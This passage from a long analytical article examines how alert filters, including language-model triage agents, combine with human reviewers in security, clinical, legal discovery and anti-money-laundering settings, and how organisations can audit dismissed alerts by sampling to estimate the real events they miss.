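Attacks accounted for 18% of the alerts in the main test, but only 0.01% of those in Illinois. If AIDA escalated harmless alerts in Illinois at the same rate as in the main test, analysts would receive about 160 of them a day, along with an average of two real ones. Only about 1% of the escalated alerts would be real, but 160 a day is far more manageable than 13,800. The model would cost roughly $1,500 a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many real alerts AIDA would close, which cannot be predicted from a test dominated by two web server rules.

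### What company accuracy figures measure

Companies that sell triage software often advertise a single accuracy figure. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*, an announcement last updated in May 2025, calls its figure "benign alert accuracy" in some places and "benign alert closure rate" in others. The table shows what 99.93% could mean for a million alerts, of which 100 (0.01%) are real.

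| Possible meaning of 99.93% | What follows | Real alerts missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless alerts that the software closes | About 700 harmless alerts remain open | Could be any number |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | About 700 wrong verdicts of either kind | Could be any number |
| Share of closed alerts that are harmless | Worse than closing alerts at random, which would score about 99.99% | Could be any number above zero |

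The first meaning fits the company's wording best. The remaining 0.07% would then be harmless alerts that the software wrongly left open, and the figure would describe wasted work, not missed attacks. Software that closed every alert would get a perfect score on this measure while missing every attack. It would also be right 99.99% of the time, because malicious alerts are rare. The announcement gives no figure for malicious alerts missed.

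The claimed scale is also puzzling. Rapid7 says its system handles more than 8 trillion alerts a week. If 0.07% of them were harmless alerts left open, analysts would have about 5.6 billion to read every week. The company may be counting raw log events as alerts, or the percentage may apply to a much smaller set.

Elastic, another security software company, has published a more detailed account of its SOC. In *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, Musquez (2026) reports that giving the company's language-model agents more context raised their share of correct verdicts from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The agents now receive instructions written for each detection rule, information about the employee involved and the outcomes of cases from the same rule in the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in the old cases, a second searches for evidence and reaches a verdict, and a third writes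 a summary for the analyst.

These additions are sensible, but the 92% is the company's own figure and measures agreement with analysts. Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. The analyst sees the agent's verdict first and can accept it with one click, which also fills in the closing notes. If the agents were right 80% of the time and analysts accepted three in five of the wrong verdicts, agreement would still be 92%. Analysts were ignoring the summaries when the figure was 60%, so some of the rise may reflect greater trust in the agents rather than better verdicts.

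A high score is also easy to reach when most cases end the same way. Musquez gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time and miss both true positives. Elastic does not report a separate miss rate, so the remaining 8% of verdicts could be needless escalations, missed attacks or a mixture. The agents are also instructed to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth, so they can mistake a common analyst error for a correct pattern.

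Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes an option that lets the company's software close an alert without a person if it classifies the alert as a false positive with confidence above a threshold the customer sets. The option is off by default. Elastic advises customers to compare the software's verdicts with their analysts' decisions first, then switch the option on one rule at a time.

A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence figures are accurate. In one case that Tsegai and colleagues describe, the role that proposes verdicts labelled a harmless series of email logins an attack, with 95% confidence. A customer could check the figures by having analysts judge the alerts rated at 95% without seeing the software's verdicts, then counting how many verdicts were right. Elastic also advises customers to monitor "true-positive escapes", meaning real events that the software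 closes, more closely than the length of the queue. That is the right priority, but escapes are much harder to measure, because the software can count the alerts it removes but not the attacks it has mistaken for harmless activity.

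## When a filter and a person share the detection

The detector, the filter and the person work in series, so their rates multiply:

share of real events acted on = detector's hit rate × share of real alerts the filter keeps × share of those the person acts on

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 real events and sends every alert to an overloaded analyst, who acts on 60% of the real ones. Then 57 events get a response. A filter that keeps 98% of real alerts loses about two of the 95. If the shorter queue allows the analyst to act on 90% of the rest, about 84 events get a response. The gain depends heavily on how much the analyst improves:

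| Analyst's response rate with the filter | Events acted on, of 100 | Share of real alerts a filter could lose before the total fell below 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no improvement) | 56 | 0% |
| 65% | 61 | 8% |
| 75% | 70 | 20% |
| 90% | 84 | 33% |

A filter could lose a third of all real alerts and still do no harm overall if the full improvement occurs, but without any improvement, even a filter that keeps 98% of them makes things slightly worse.

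The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that all events are equally serious and that the person's response improves. The errors are often not independent, because an alert that is hard for the filter is probably hard for the person too. In the extreme case, a filter that dismissed a third of real alerts would dismiss only ones the analyst used to ignore. The analyst would still act on 57 events, but out of 63 real alerts instead of 95, so the response rate would rise from 60% to 90% without anyone working differently. A higher response rate after a filter is introduced is therefore weak evidence that people have become more attentive.

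When some events are more serious than others, a filter can increase the total number of events that staff answer while reducing the number of emergencies they answer. Suppose five of the 100 events are emergencies, which the detector always catches and staff answer 95% of the time. If the two alerts that the filter loses are both emergencies, the average number of emergencies answered falls from 4.8 to 2.9, while the total for all events rises from 57 to 84.

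### A threshold for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms in which a machine alerts a person who then checks the data. Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give the best hit and false alarm rates for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the machine and person together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their joint performance.

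The detector in the opening worked case makes 10,000 checks for 10 real events. Suppose one person can investigate 200 alerts over the same period, opens them in no particular order and recognises every real event they open.

| Miss cost used to set the threshold, in false alarms | Alerts | Real events among them | Real events the person finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1,009 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
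| 100 | 130 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 17 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A designer who considers a miss 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the first row when judging the machine alone. With that setting, the person would find about two events in ten. The best setting for the machine and person together produces about 200 alerts, eight of them real. If staff had time for 1,100 alerts, because of a second shift or a quiet night, the most lenient setting would be best again.

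The person also has a threshold, which should ideally depend on whether the machine has sounded an alert. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that an event is more probable after an alert than after silence, so someone with their own view of the data should need less evidence to act after an alert. In the worked case, the odds against a real event are about 105 to 1 after an alert and 18,000 to 1 after silence, so the person should require evidence about 170 times as strong to act after silence as after an alert. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. A designer who tunes a machine for an ideal user will therefore overestimate how well the machine and the person can perform together.

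### Whether people respond better to a shorter queue

Removing false alarms raises the predictive value of the remaining alerts, which should make people more willing to act on them. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested whether this greater willingness could make up for the real events that the machine no longer reports. Sixty students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked a new container of product every six seconds. The students could not inspect the containers, and they lost two points each time they repaired a sound container or let a faulty one through.

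About 30 of the 100 containers were faulty. A lenient alarm with a predictive value of 43% flagged about 29 of them, and a strict one with a predictive value of 69% flagged about 23. Students with the strict alarm still let fewer faulty containers through, because they repaired every container it flagged, while most students with the lenient alarm answered only some of its alarms. To do equally well, students with the lenient alarm would have had to answer about 79% of its true alarms.

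The scoring helps to explain this result. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost a student two points, so answering an alarm that was right 43% of the time lost more on average than ignoring it. A student trying to maximize their score would therefore have ignored every alarm from the lenient system and answered every alarm from the strict one. If a missed fault had lost ten times as many points as a needless repair, it would have been best to answer every alarm from either system, and the lenient system would have been better for anyone who did so.

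The predictive values were also far higher than those of most alarms for rare events. Zirk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the share of people who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as predictive value rose from 50% to 90%. At predictive values below 40%, many more people ignored nearly all alarms. In the worked case, a filter that kept 98% of real alerts and removed 90% of false ones would raise the predictive value from 0.9% to 8.5%, which is still well below the range in which laboratory participants answered reliably.

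Professionals may still respond well to alerts of low predictive value, as the nurses filmed in 2017 did when a child was in danger, and they may have less room to improve. The intensive care unit that cut its alarms reported no faster responses, so a hospital cannot safely assume a jump from 60% to 90%. It would need to measure the change, using the same kinds of real event before and after.

### Checking less while the system is silent

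People also find problems by looking for themselves, which the series model leaves out. They may look less when the system is dependable. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied this in a flight simulation with 24 adults, who steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software corrected most of them, but when it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

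For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Both groups noticed the faults the software missed about equally often at first, but they soon diverged. The group with changing software was detecting more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while the group with constant software stayed at a low level. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

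People whose software had constant reliability did no better when it missed seven faults per block than when it missed two. Within this range, constant reliability led to complacency, and its level made little difference. In a later report on 40 participants, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that the effect took about 20 minutes to appear. It did not occur when watching the gauges was the only task, so competing work seems to be necessary.

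These participants had at least two missed faults to find every ten minutes, whereas a security analyst might wait months for one. Such long waits could make complacency worse at work, but an experiment with frequent faults can't establish that. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not remove it.

Reduced checking also changes the opening calculation. Suppose that, before the filter, staff on their rounds found 30% of the 43 events that got no response to an alert. They would then have caught about 70 events in total, not 57. If the filter makes staff check so much less that they find only 5% of the remaining events, the new total is about 85. The filter still helps, but staff catch only 15 more events with it instead of 27, and it could lose only a fifth of real alerts, instead of a third,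 before doing harm.

### Rare targets and lost practice

Reviewing alerts is a kind of visual search, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials. Psychologists have since found the same effect in searches of X-rayed luggage, mammograms and road scenes, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show it.

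Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, searchers' d′ changes little, but they demand more evidence before reporting a target and may also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and that hits and false alarms both fall. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. Drifting attention and a stricter threshold could both cause misses, but they call for different remedies, since a reminder that threats exist will not help someone whose attention has drifted.

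Laboratory figures may overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, searchers adopted a stricter threshold when targets were rare only if they were told after each trial whether they had answered correctly. Apparently, they learned to expect no target after many confirmed "nothing there" answers.

A filter can reduce the problem by making real events less rare in the queue. In the worked case, their share rose from about 1% to 8.5%, which is still rare by laboratory standards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer. It also describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with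 feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Real alerts are much rarer among those the filter dismissed, at only about one in 4,700 in the worked case. Staff who work only on escalated alerts would rarely see dismissed ones, and might not recognise a real one among them if the filter failed or someone asked them to take over.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this loss of practice by treating a person and an automated checker as independent sources of evidence about an error. For a fixed false alarm rate,

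miss rate = Φ(a − b√I)

Here *I* is the sum of the baseline evidence, the person's contribution and the checker's. The size of the error is *b*, *a* is the threshold that the false alarm rate sets, and Φ gives the area of a standard bell curve below a point. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5%, *b* is 0.7, the baseline is 1 and a working checker contributes 16. A practised person contributes 8 and an unpractised one 1. The miss rates are then:

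| | Checker working | Checker out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Practised person | 3% | 32% |
| Unpractised person | 9% | 74% |

The loss of practice lowers performance by only six percentage points while the checker works, which an organisation could easily overlook, but by 42 points when the checker breaks down.

### Dismissing, ranking, grading and deferring

A filter that dismisses alerts saves the most time, but the person can't correct its mistakes. Ranking the alerts instead, as Uetz and colleagues did, lets the person read further down the list on a quiet day. But if the same kind of alert ranks at the bottom every day, nobody will ever read it, even though no one decided to ignore it.

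Graded alarms show how likely an event is, for example with yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such a display in the 1980s with people who tracked a target while judging four numbers. The display helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their workload.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms among 44 students, using the same simulated plant as the later study of lenient and strict alarms. Each system raised 68 alerts, about 29 of them true. The students had no information except the alarm, so the numbers of true and false alerts they answered can be estimated from how many they answered at each alarm level.

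| Alarm system | Alerts answered, of 68 | Faulty containers repaired, of 30 | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two levels (yellow, red) | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Three levels (yellow, amber, red) | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Students answered all 16 red alerts in both graded systems. In the three-level system, they also answered 12 of the 18 amber alerts but only one of the 34 yellow ones. Grading clearly reduced needless repairs. The estimated number of missed faults also fell, from 14 to 10, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in misses, and an experiment this small could easily have failed to detect one.

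The students may have benefited more from a stricter threshold than from the extra information. They ignored nearly all yellow alerts, which made the three-level system work much like a strict one-level alarm. In the 2020 experiment, a strict one-level alarm led to significantly fewer misses than either graded system. Other results are also mixed, and the cockpit study by Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from grading. Zirk and colleagues still recommend the three-level system as a compromise, because designers who could be blamed for a missed event are unlikely to choose an alarm designed to miss some. Yellow alerts also stay on the screen for anyone who has time to investigate them.

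Deferral uses two thresholds for the estimated probability that an event is real. The machine acts by itself above the upper threshold, closes the case below the lower one and sends cases in between to a person. For example, suppose that in the three-level system a person with better information than the machine recognises 90% of the faulty containers they check and wrongly repairs 10% of the sound ones.

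| Design | Containers the person checks | Faulty containers repaired, of 30 | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks every alert | 68 | 26.1 | 3.9 |
| Filter dismisses yellow, person checks amber and red | 34 | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Machine repairs red, person checks yellow and amber | 52 | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| Machine repairs red, dismisses yellow, person checks amber | 18 | 22.1 | 2.9 |

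Letting the machine repair the red cases saves 16 checks and repairs slightly more faulty containers than checking everything. The last design needs only 18 checks and repairs more faulty containers than dismissing yellow alone, because nobody overrules a correct red alert. Both deferral designs are suitable only if acting wrongly has minor consequences. Repairing a sound container wastes a few minutes, but mistakenly shutting down a hospital's network or giving a patient a drug could do serious harm.

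The deferred cases are also the hardest, so the person may do worse on them than on the full queue. If the person recognised less than about 81% of the faulty containers among the yellow and amber alerts, the third design would repair fewer faulty containers overall than a person who checked every alert and recognised 90% of the faulty ones. Testing people on ordinary alerts would not reveal this drop in accuracy, so designers need to test them on the cases the machine defers.

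Giving people more information about an aid can also make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared more and less transparent versions of a detection aid. People made more false alarms with the more transparent version when the aid was right 33% of the time (by about 0.3 standard deviations) or 66% of the time (by about 0.45), but not when it was right 83% of the time. More transparency therefore did not help people discount a poor aid.

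### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence. Sorkin and Woods modelled the machine and the person as watching partly correlated noisy channels, meaning that the same disturbance can mislead both. If each separates events from non-events equally well and the pair combines their evidence in the best possible way, then

combined d′ = individual d′ × √[2 ÷ (1 + r)]

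where *r* is the correlation between their errors. For an individual d′ of 2 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Combined d′ | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 66% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 64% |

The filter or the person alone would have a hit rate of 64%. Adding a second judge raises it to 88% if the two judges' errors are independent, but by only two percentage points if their errors correlate at 0.9. An analyst who reads only the summary that a language model wrote for its own verdict is close to the high-correlation case, because the analyst cannot notice a suspicious login that the summary leaves out.

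The effect of a second check on misses depends on its purpose. Suppose a filter and a person would each miss 10% of real events. If the person sees only the alerts the filter passes, together they detect 81% of events when their errors are independent and 90% when their errors are identical, because in the second case the person never rejects a real alert that the filter kept. But the person also rejects none of the filter's false alarms. If the person instead checks the dismissed alerts for missed events, misses fall from 10% to 1% when errors are independent and stay at 10% when they are identical.

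A machine's errors can also lead people into error, even when they can see all the evidence. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, incorrect marks from a detection aid led participants to make more false alarms than they did with no mark. They made fewer false alarms when they used the aid interactively than when its marks appeared automatically. One way to keep the two judgements separate is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's result, though this gives up some of the time the filter was meant to save.

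It is cheaper to give the person at least one source of information that the filter does not use. A nurse can look at the patient, and an analyst can ask an employee whether they really logged in at 3 a.m. Enbridge's control room staff could have called the emergency dispatchers near Marshall.

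## Estimating missed events from a sample of dismissed alerts

A team that reviews only the alerts its filter escalates can learn what share of those were real, but not how many real alerts the filter dismissed. Suppose that in one month a filter dismisses 100,000 alerts and escalates 2,000, of which analysts find 200 to be real. The predictive value of the escalated alerts is 10%. If the team counts only the real alerts it knows about, the filter will seem to have escalated every real alert, even if 300 of those it dismissed were also real.

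Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. The test's sensitivity looks too high because the calculation leaves out most of the cancers the test misses.

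The bias remains if the team checks a few dismissed alerts and simply adds them to its totals. Suppose the filter kept 200 real alerts and dismissed 100,000 alerts, 100 of which were real. Analysts check 1,000 of the dismissed alerts and find one real alert. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a "complete case analysis" as leaving out every unverified case. Using that method, the team would calculate that the filter kept 200 of 201 real alerts, or 99.5%, when it actually kept 200 of 300, or 67%.

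### The Begg–Greenes correction

Two researchers, Begg and Greenes, proposed a simple correction, which assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones with the same test result. For a filter whose escalated alerts have all been checked, it works like this:

estimated missed alerts = dismissed alerts × (real alerts found ÷ dismissed alerts checked)

estimated share kept = real alerts escalated ÷ (real alerts escalated + estimated missed alerts)

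One real alert in 1,000 scales up to 100 in 100,000, which gives the correct share of 67%.

The correction depends on how the team chose which alerts to check. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that the choice must not depend on the patient's true condition once the test result and other recorded information are taken into account. For a filter, this means the dismissed alerts that were checked must be as likely to be real as the unchecked ones with the same recorded features.

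This condition rarely holds in ordinary work, because analysts usually reopen a dismissed alert after a complaint or on a hunch. If they reopened 200 alerts this way and found 20 real ones, the formula would give an estimate of 10,000 missed alerts even if there were only 100. The team could adjust for recorded features, such as the detection rule, but not for a hunch that nobody wrote down. Choosing the alerts at random solves this problem, because the choice then doesn't depend on whether an alert is real.

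A random sample can still be too small. The PSA paper's simulations showed that corrections for verification bias were inadequate when there were few false negatives. The table shows why, using 1,000 alerts drawn at random from the 100,000, 100 of which are real.

| Real alerts in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed alerts | Estimated share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
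| 1 | 37% | 100 | 67% |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 50% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300 or more | 40% or less |

More than a third of the time, the corrected estimate would be that the filter missed nothing.

### What a clean sample can rule out

To audit a filter, a team must keep every dismissed alert, along with the evidence a reviewer would need to judge it. The team draws a random sample of these alerts, and reviewers judge each one without seeing the filter's decision. Otherwise they may just accept that decision, as Elastic's analysts could do with one click. The team should also mix in some escalated alerts, so that reviewers can't assume every alert they see was dismissed. To estimate how many real alerts the filter missed, the team divides the number found in the dismissed sample by the fraction of dismissed alerts it sampled.

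Suppose a filter keeps 200 real alerts and dismisses 100,000 alerts, and reviewers find no real alerts in a random sample of 1,000 of those dismissed. If a share *p* of all dismissed alerts were real, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. Three divided by the sample size approximates this bound. The filter may therefore have dismissed as many as 300 real alerts (0.3% of 100,000), in which case it kept only 200 of 500, or 40%.

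The 0.3% is the share of dismissed alerts that are real, which lawyers who test discarded documents call "elusion". It differs from the filter miss rate, which is the share of real alerts that the filter dismisses and could be as high as 60% here. Ndichu and colleagues give under 2% as a typical limit on the miss rate for security filters in use. With 200 real alerts escalated, a miss rate under 2% allows at most four missed alerts.

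The next table shows how large a clean sample the team would need to rule out various numbers of missed alerts.

| Dismissed alerts reviewed, none real | Real alerts that could remain (95% upper bound) | Lowest plausible share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 | 40% |
| 2,400 | 123 | 62% |
| 6,000 | 48 | 81% |
| 24,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 4 | 98% |

These figures account for the larger samples including a large share of the dismissed alerts. Ignoring this would raise the sample needed to rule out more than ten missed alerts from about 24,000 to about 27,000. At one minute each, reviewing 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours, about a quarter of the time the filter saves by dismissing 100,000.

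The team can spread this work over time. If it reviewed 1,000 of each month's 100,000 dismissed alerts and found no real ones all year, the upper bound would still be about 300 missed alerts, but for the whole year. If the filter escalated 2,400 real alerts over the same period, it would have kept at least 89% of real alerts. This figure is an average over the year, so a bad month after a software update could go unnoticed.

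The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for lawyers, says that when relevant documents are extremely rare, a sample large enough to be informative may be too expensive. Lawyers then need other kinds of evidence. The guide also advises against excluding documents if checking the exclusion would cost more than the exclusion saves. The same advice makes sense for alert filters, although a team must decide how small a miss rate it needs to confirm before it can work out the cost of checking.

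### Sampling by the filter's score

Most filters give each alert a score, and a team can use it to look harder where real alerts are more likely. Suppose 5,000 of the dismissed alerts had scores just below the threshold for escalation and the other 95,000 scored lower. The team draws 500 from each group. To estimate the total, it weights each real alert it finds by how many dismissed alerts that one represents:

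estimated missed alerts = sum, over the real alerts found, of 1 ÷ (chance of selection)

| Group | Dismissed | Reviewed | Weight of each find | Real alerts found | Estimated missed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 4 | 40 | About 90 |
| Lower scores | 95,000 | 500 | 190 | 0 | 0 | About 570 |

The estimate is 40 missed alerts, all in the higher-scored group, but most of the uncertainty is in the lower-scored group. One real alert in the sample from that group would add 190 to the estimate. A team that looked only at the 40 might lower the threshold slightly, which would not catch a type of attack that the filter gives very low scores.

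The estimate of the total is most precise when the number of reviews in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of real alerts in the group. If 0.8% of the higher-scored alerts and 0.01% of the lower-scored ones were real, about two-thirds of the reviews should go to the lower-scored group. Real alerts would be 80 times rarer there, but the square root reduces that to a factor of about 9, and the group is 19 times larger. Spending nearly all the reviews on the higher-scored alerts would find more real ones but make the estimate less precise.

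Weighting works only if every dismissed alert has some chance of selection. If the team never samples alerts from a certain rule or office, no weighting can account for the events missed there.

### Reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers recognise only 80% of real alerts, a sample of 1,000 in which they find no real alerts is about as informative as a perfectly reviewed sample of 800. The upper bound on missed alerts rises from about 300 to about 375, and the lowest plausible share of real alerts kept by the filter falls from 40% to 35%.

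False positives can distort the result even more. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless alerts real, they will report about five real alerts in a sample of 1,000 that contains none. Scaled up, those five become an estimated 500 missed alerts, and a filter that dismissed no real alerts appears to have kept only 29% of them.

If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the share of alerts that reviewers called real:

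true share = (observed share − reviewers' false positive rate) ÷ (reviewers' hit rate − reviewers' false positive rate)

Suppose reviewers with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% judge seven in every 1,000 dismissed alerts to be real. For 100,000 dismissed alerts, correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate of missed alerts from 700 to about 250. If the false positive rate were 0.7%, the corrected estimate would be zero. When real alerts are this rare, the team would need to know the reviewers' false positive rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, which is rarely possible.

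A better solution is to have someone with more time and information re-examine every alert that the reviewer called real. With only seven such alerts in 1,000, this takes little work and could remove most of the false positives. It cannot recover real alerts that the reviewer called harmless, and such mistakes are especially likely in an audit of dismissed alerts because people tend to overlook targets that rarely appear.

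Mixing escalated alerts into the reviewers' queue makes real events less rare there and lets the team count how many of the confirmed events reviewers recognise. This count probably overstates how well they recognise real events among the dismissed alerts, which may be harder for people as well as for the filter. As with any second check, reviewers also need some information the filter did not use.

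### Testing discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers in the United States have used this kind of audit for years. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. Software can rank them so that people read only those most likely to be relevant, but some of the unread documents may be relevant too.

*There is no one size fits all sample size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of electronic legal discovery specialists, describes the usual check as an elusion test. Lawyers draw a random sample from the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over, and count how many are relevant. The article says the test is popular partly because estimating recall directly becomes burdensome when few documents are relevant. But elusion alone does not show recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

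The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a fuller procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case. For a software-assisted review, it required random samples of 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that a person had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 as a single set, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it before. The table applies the court's formula to an invented collection of a million documents.

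| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 150,000 | 10 of 500 | 3,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 800,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 8,000 |

The estimated recall is 45,000 out of 56,000, or 80%. Only 1% of the documents the software excluded were relevant, but they made up 14% of all relevant documents. The procedure also separates the software's errors from human reviewers' errors, which a single elusion test cannot do. The court required sampling even for reviews done entirely by people.

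The court considered a recall of about 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but not sufficient by itself. The lawyers also had to consider whether the missed documents contained anything new and important. A miss rate of 20% to 30% may be acceptable when many of the missed documents repeat information found in others, but it would be far too high for a filter on cardiac arrest alarms, where each missed event may be a different patient.

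Lawyers often choose the sample size by convention. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early work in the field used 2,399 documents because that number gives a margin of error of 2% with 95% confidence, and this led to an "odd fixation" on the number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to describing samples by a margin of error and prefers simply stating their size. This objection is sound when real events are rare. In the alert example, 2% of the dismissed alerts would be 2,000, ten times the number of real alerts escalated. But that margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the sample is relevant. If a sample of 2,400 contains no real alerts, it rules out more than about 123 missed alerts, which is a much more useful figure.

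The opposing side receives the sample results and any relevant documents it is entitled to see, and it can dispute whether the review is complete. It has a strong reason to look for missed evidence. Few alert filters have a reviewer with a similar incentive, because the team that checks a filter often benefits from fewer alerts.

### Testing below a bank's alert threshold

Banks must watch for money laundering, and most use software that raises an alert when a transaction or pattern of transactions crosses a threshold. In "below-the-line" testing, investigators examine a sample of activity just under the threshold to see whether the threshold should be lower. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* recommends that banks with many transactions consider moving thresholds up and down in a test system and measuring the output. The number of extra alerts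 shows how much work a lower threshold would add, but investigators have to examine those alerts to find out what the current threshold misses.

According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crime agency, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software produced so that it could employ fewer investigators. The bank tested the effect by having investigators review a sample of activity just below the limits for an alert and counting how often they filed a suspicious activity report, the form a bank sends to the government when it suspects a crime. It ran these tests for about five years, then stopped because it did not like the results.

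According to a statement of facts that U.S. Bank's parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank had tested 47 items less than 10% outside the alert threshold by October 2009, and 17 of them had led to a report. An internal memo gave this rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In the year to November 2011, the rates for the four rules it tested ranged from 30% to 80%. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators. In April 2012, it ended the tests instead.

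The minutes of the meeting recorded a different reason, that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This claim was based on a small analysis in which fewer than half had done so, and it did not account for the delay for those who did. The bank later re-examined its records, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports on $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because of its alert limits.

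The bank's sample of 47 items from just below the threshold produced 17 reports, so the true rate there was probably between a quarter and a half, and the bank was clearly missing a lot. Showing that an alert filter almost never misses an event takes far more evidence, and might require a sample of 24,000 with no missed events. A small audit is still worth doing, even if it could never prove that a filter is safe, because it may quickly reveal a serious problem.

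Testing discarded documents estimates how much a review missed overall, while below-the-line testing helps a bank decide whether to move its threshold. U.S. Bank could not have applied its 36% figure to all the activity below its limits, because items just below a threshold are usually more suspicious than those further down. A clean result near the threshold would not rule out problems further down either. In the alert example, testing only the 5,000 higher-scored alerts would find the estimated 40 missed ones but provide no information about the other 95,000.

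Below-the-line tests also overlook alerts that a bank loses for other reasons, because those alerts can be far from any threshold. U.S. Bank's software raised no new alert on an account that had already triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts about wire transfers, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100. A complete audit needs to sample from everything nobody reviewed, including repeat alerts that a rule suppressed and alerts still in a queue.

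HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a bank whose practice is closer to the discovery method. A machine learning model closes alerts it scores as low-risk, and staff check a sample of them. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the model closed incorrectly. If this is a percentage of all closed alerts, it measures elusion and could be tiny even if the model misses most suspicious activity. To estimate the miss rate, the bank would also need to count the suspicious cases among the alerts the model kept.

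### From missed alerts to missed events

The examples above treat each real alert as a separate event, but one event can raise many alerts, and a filter misses the event only if it dismisses all of them. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, a single attack produced nearly all the real alerts in the later period. A filter that dismissed half of that attack's alerts would have a high miss rate for alerts, but an analyst could still find the attack through the other half.

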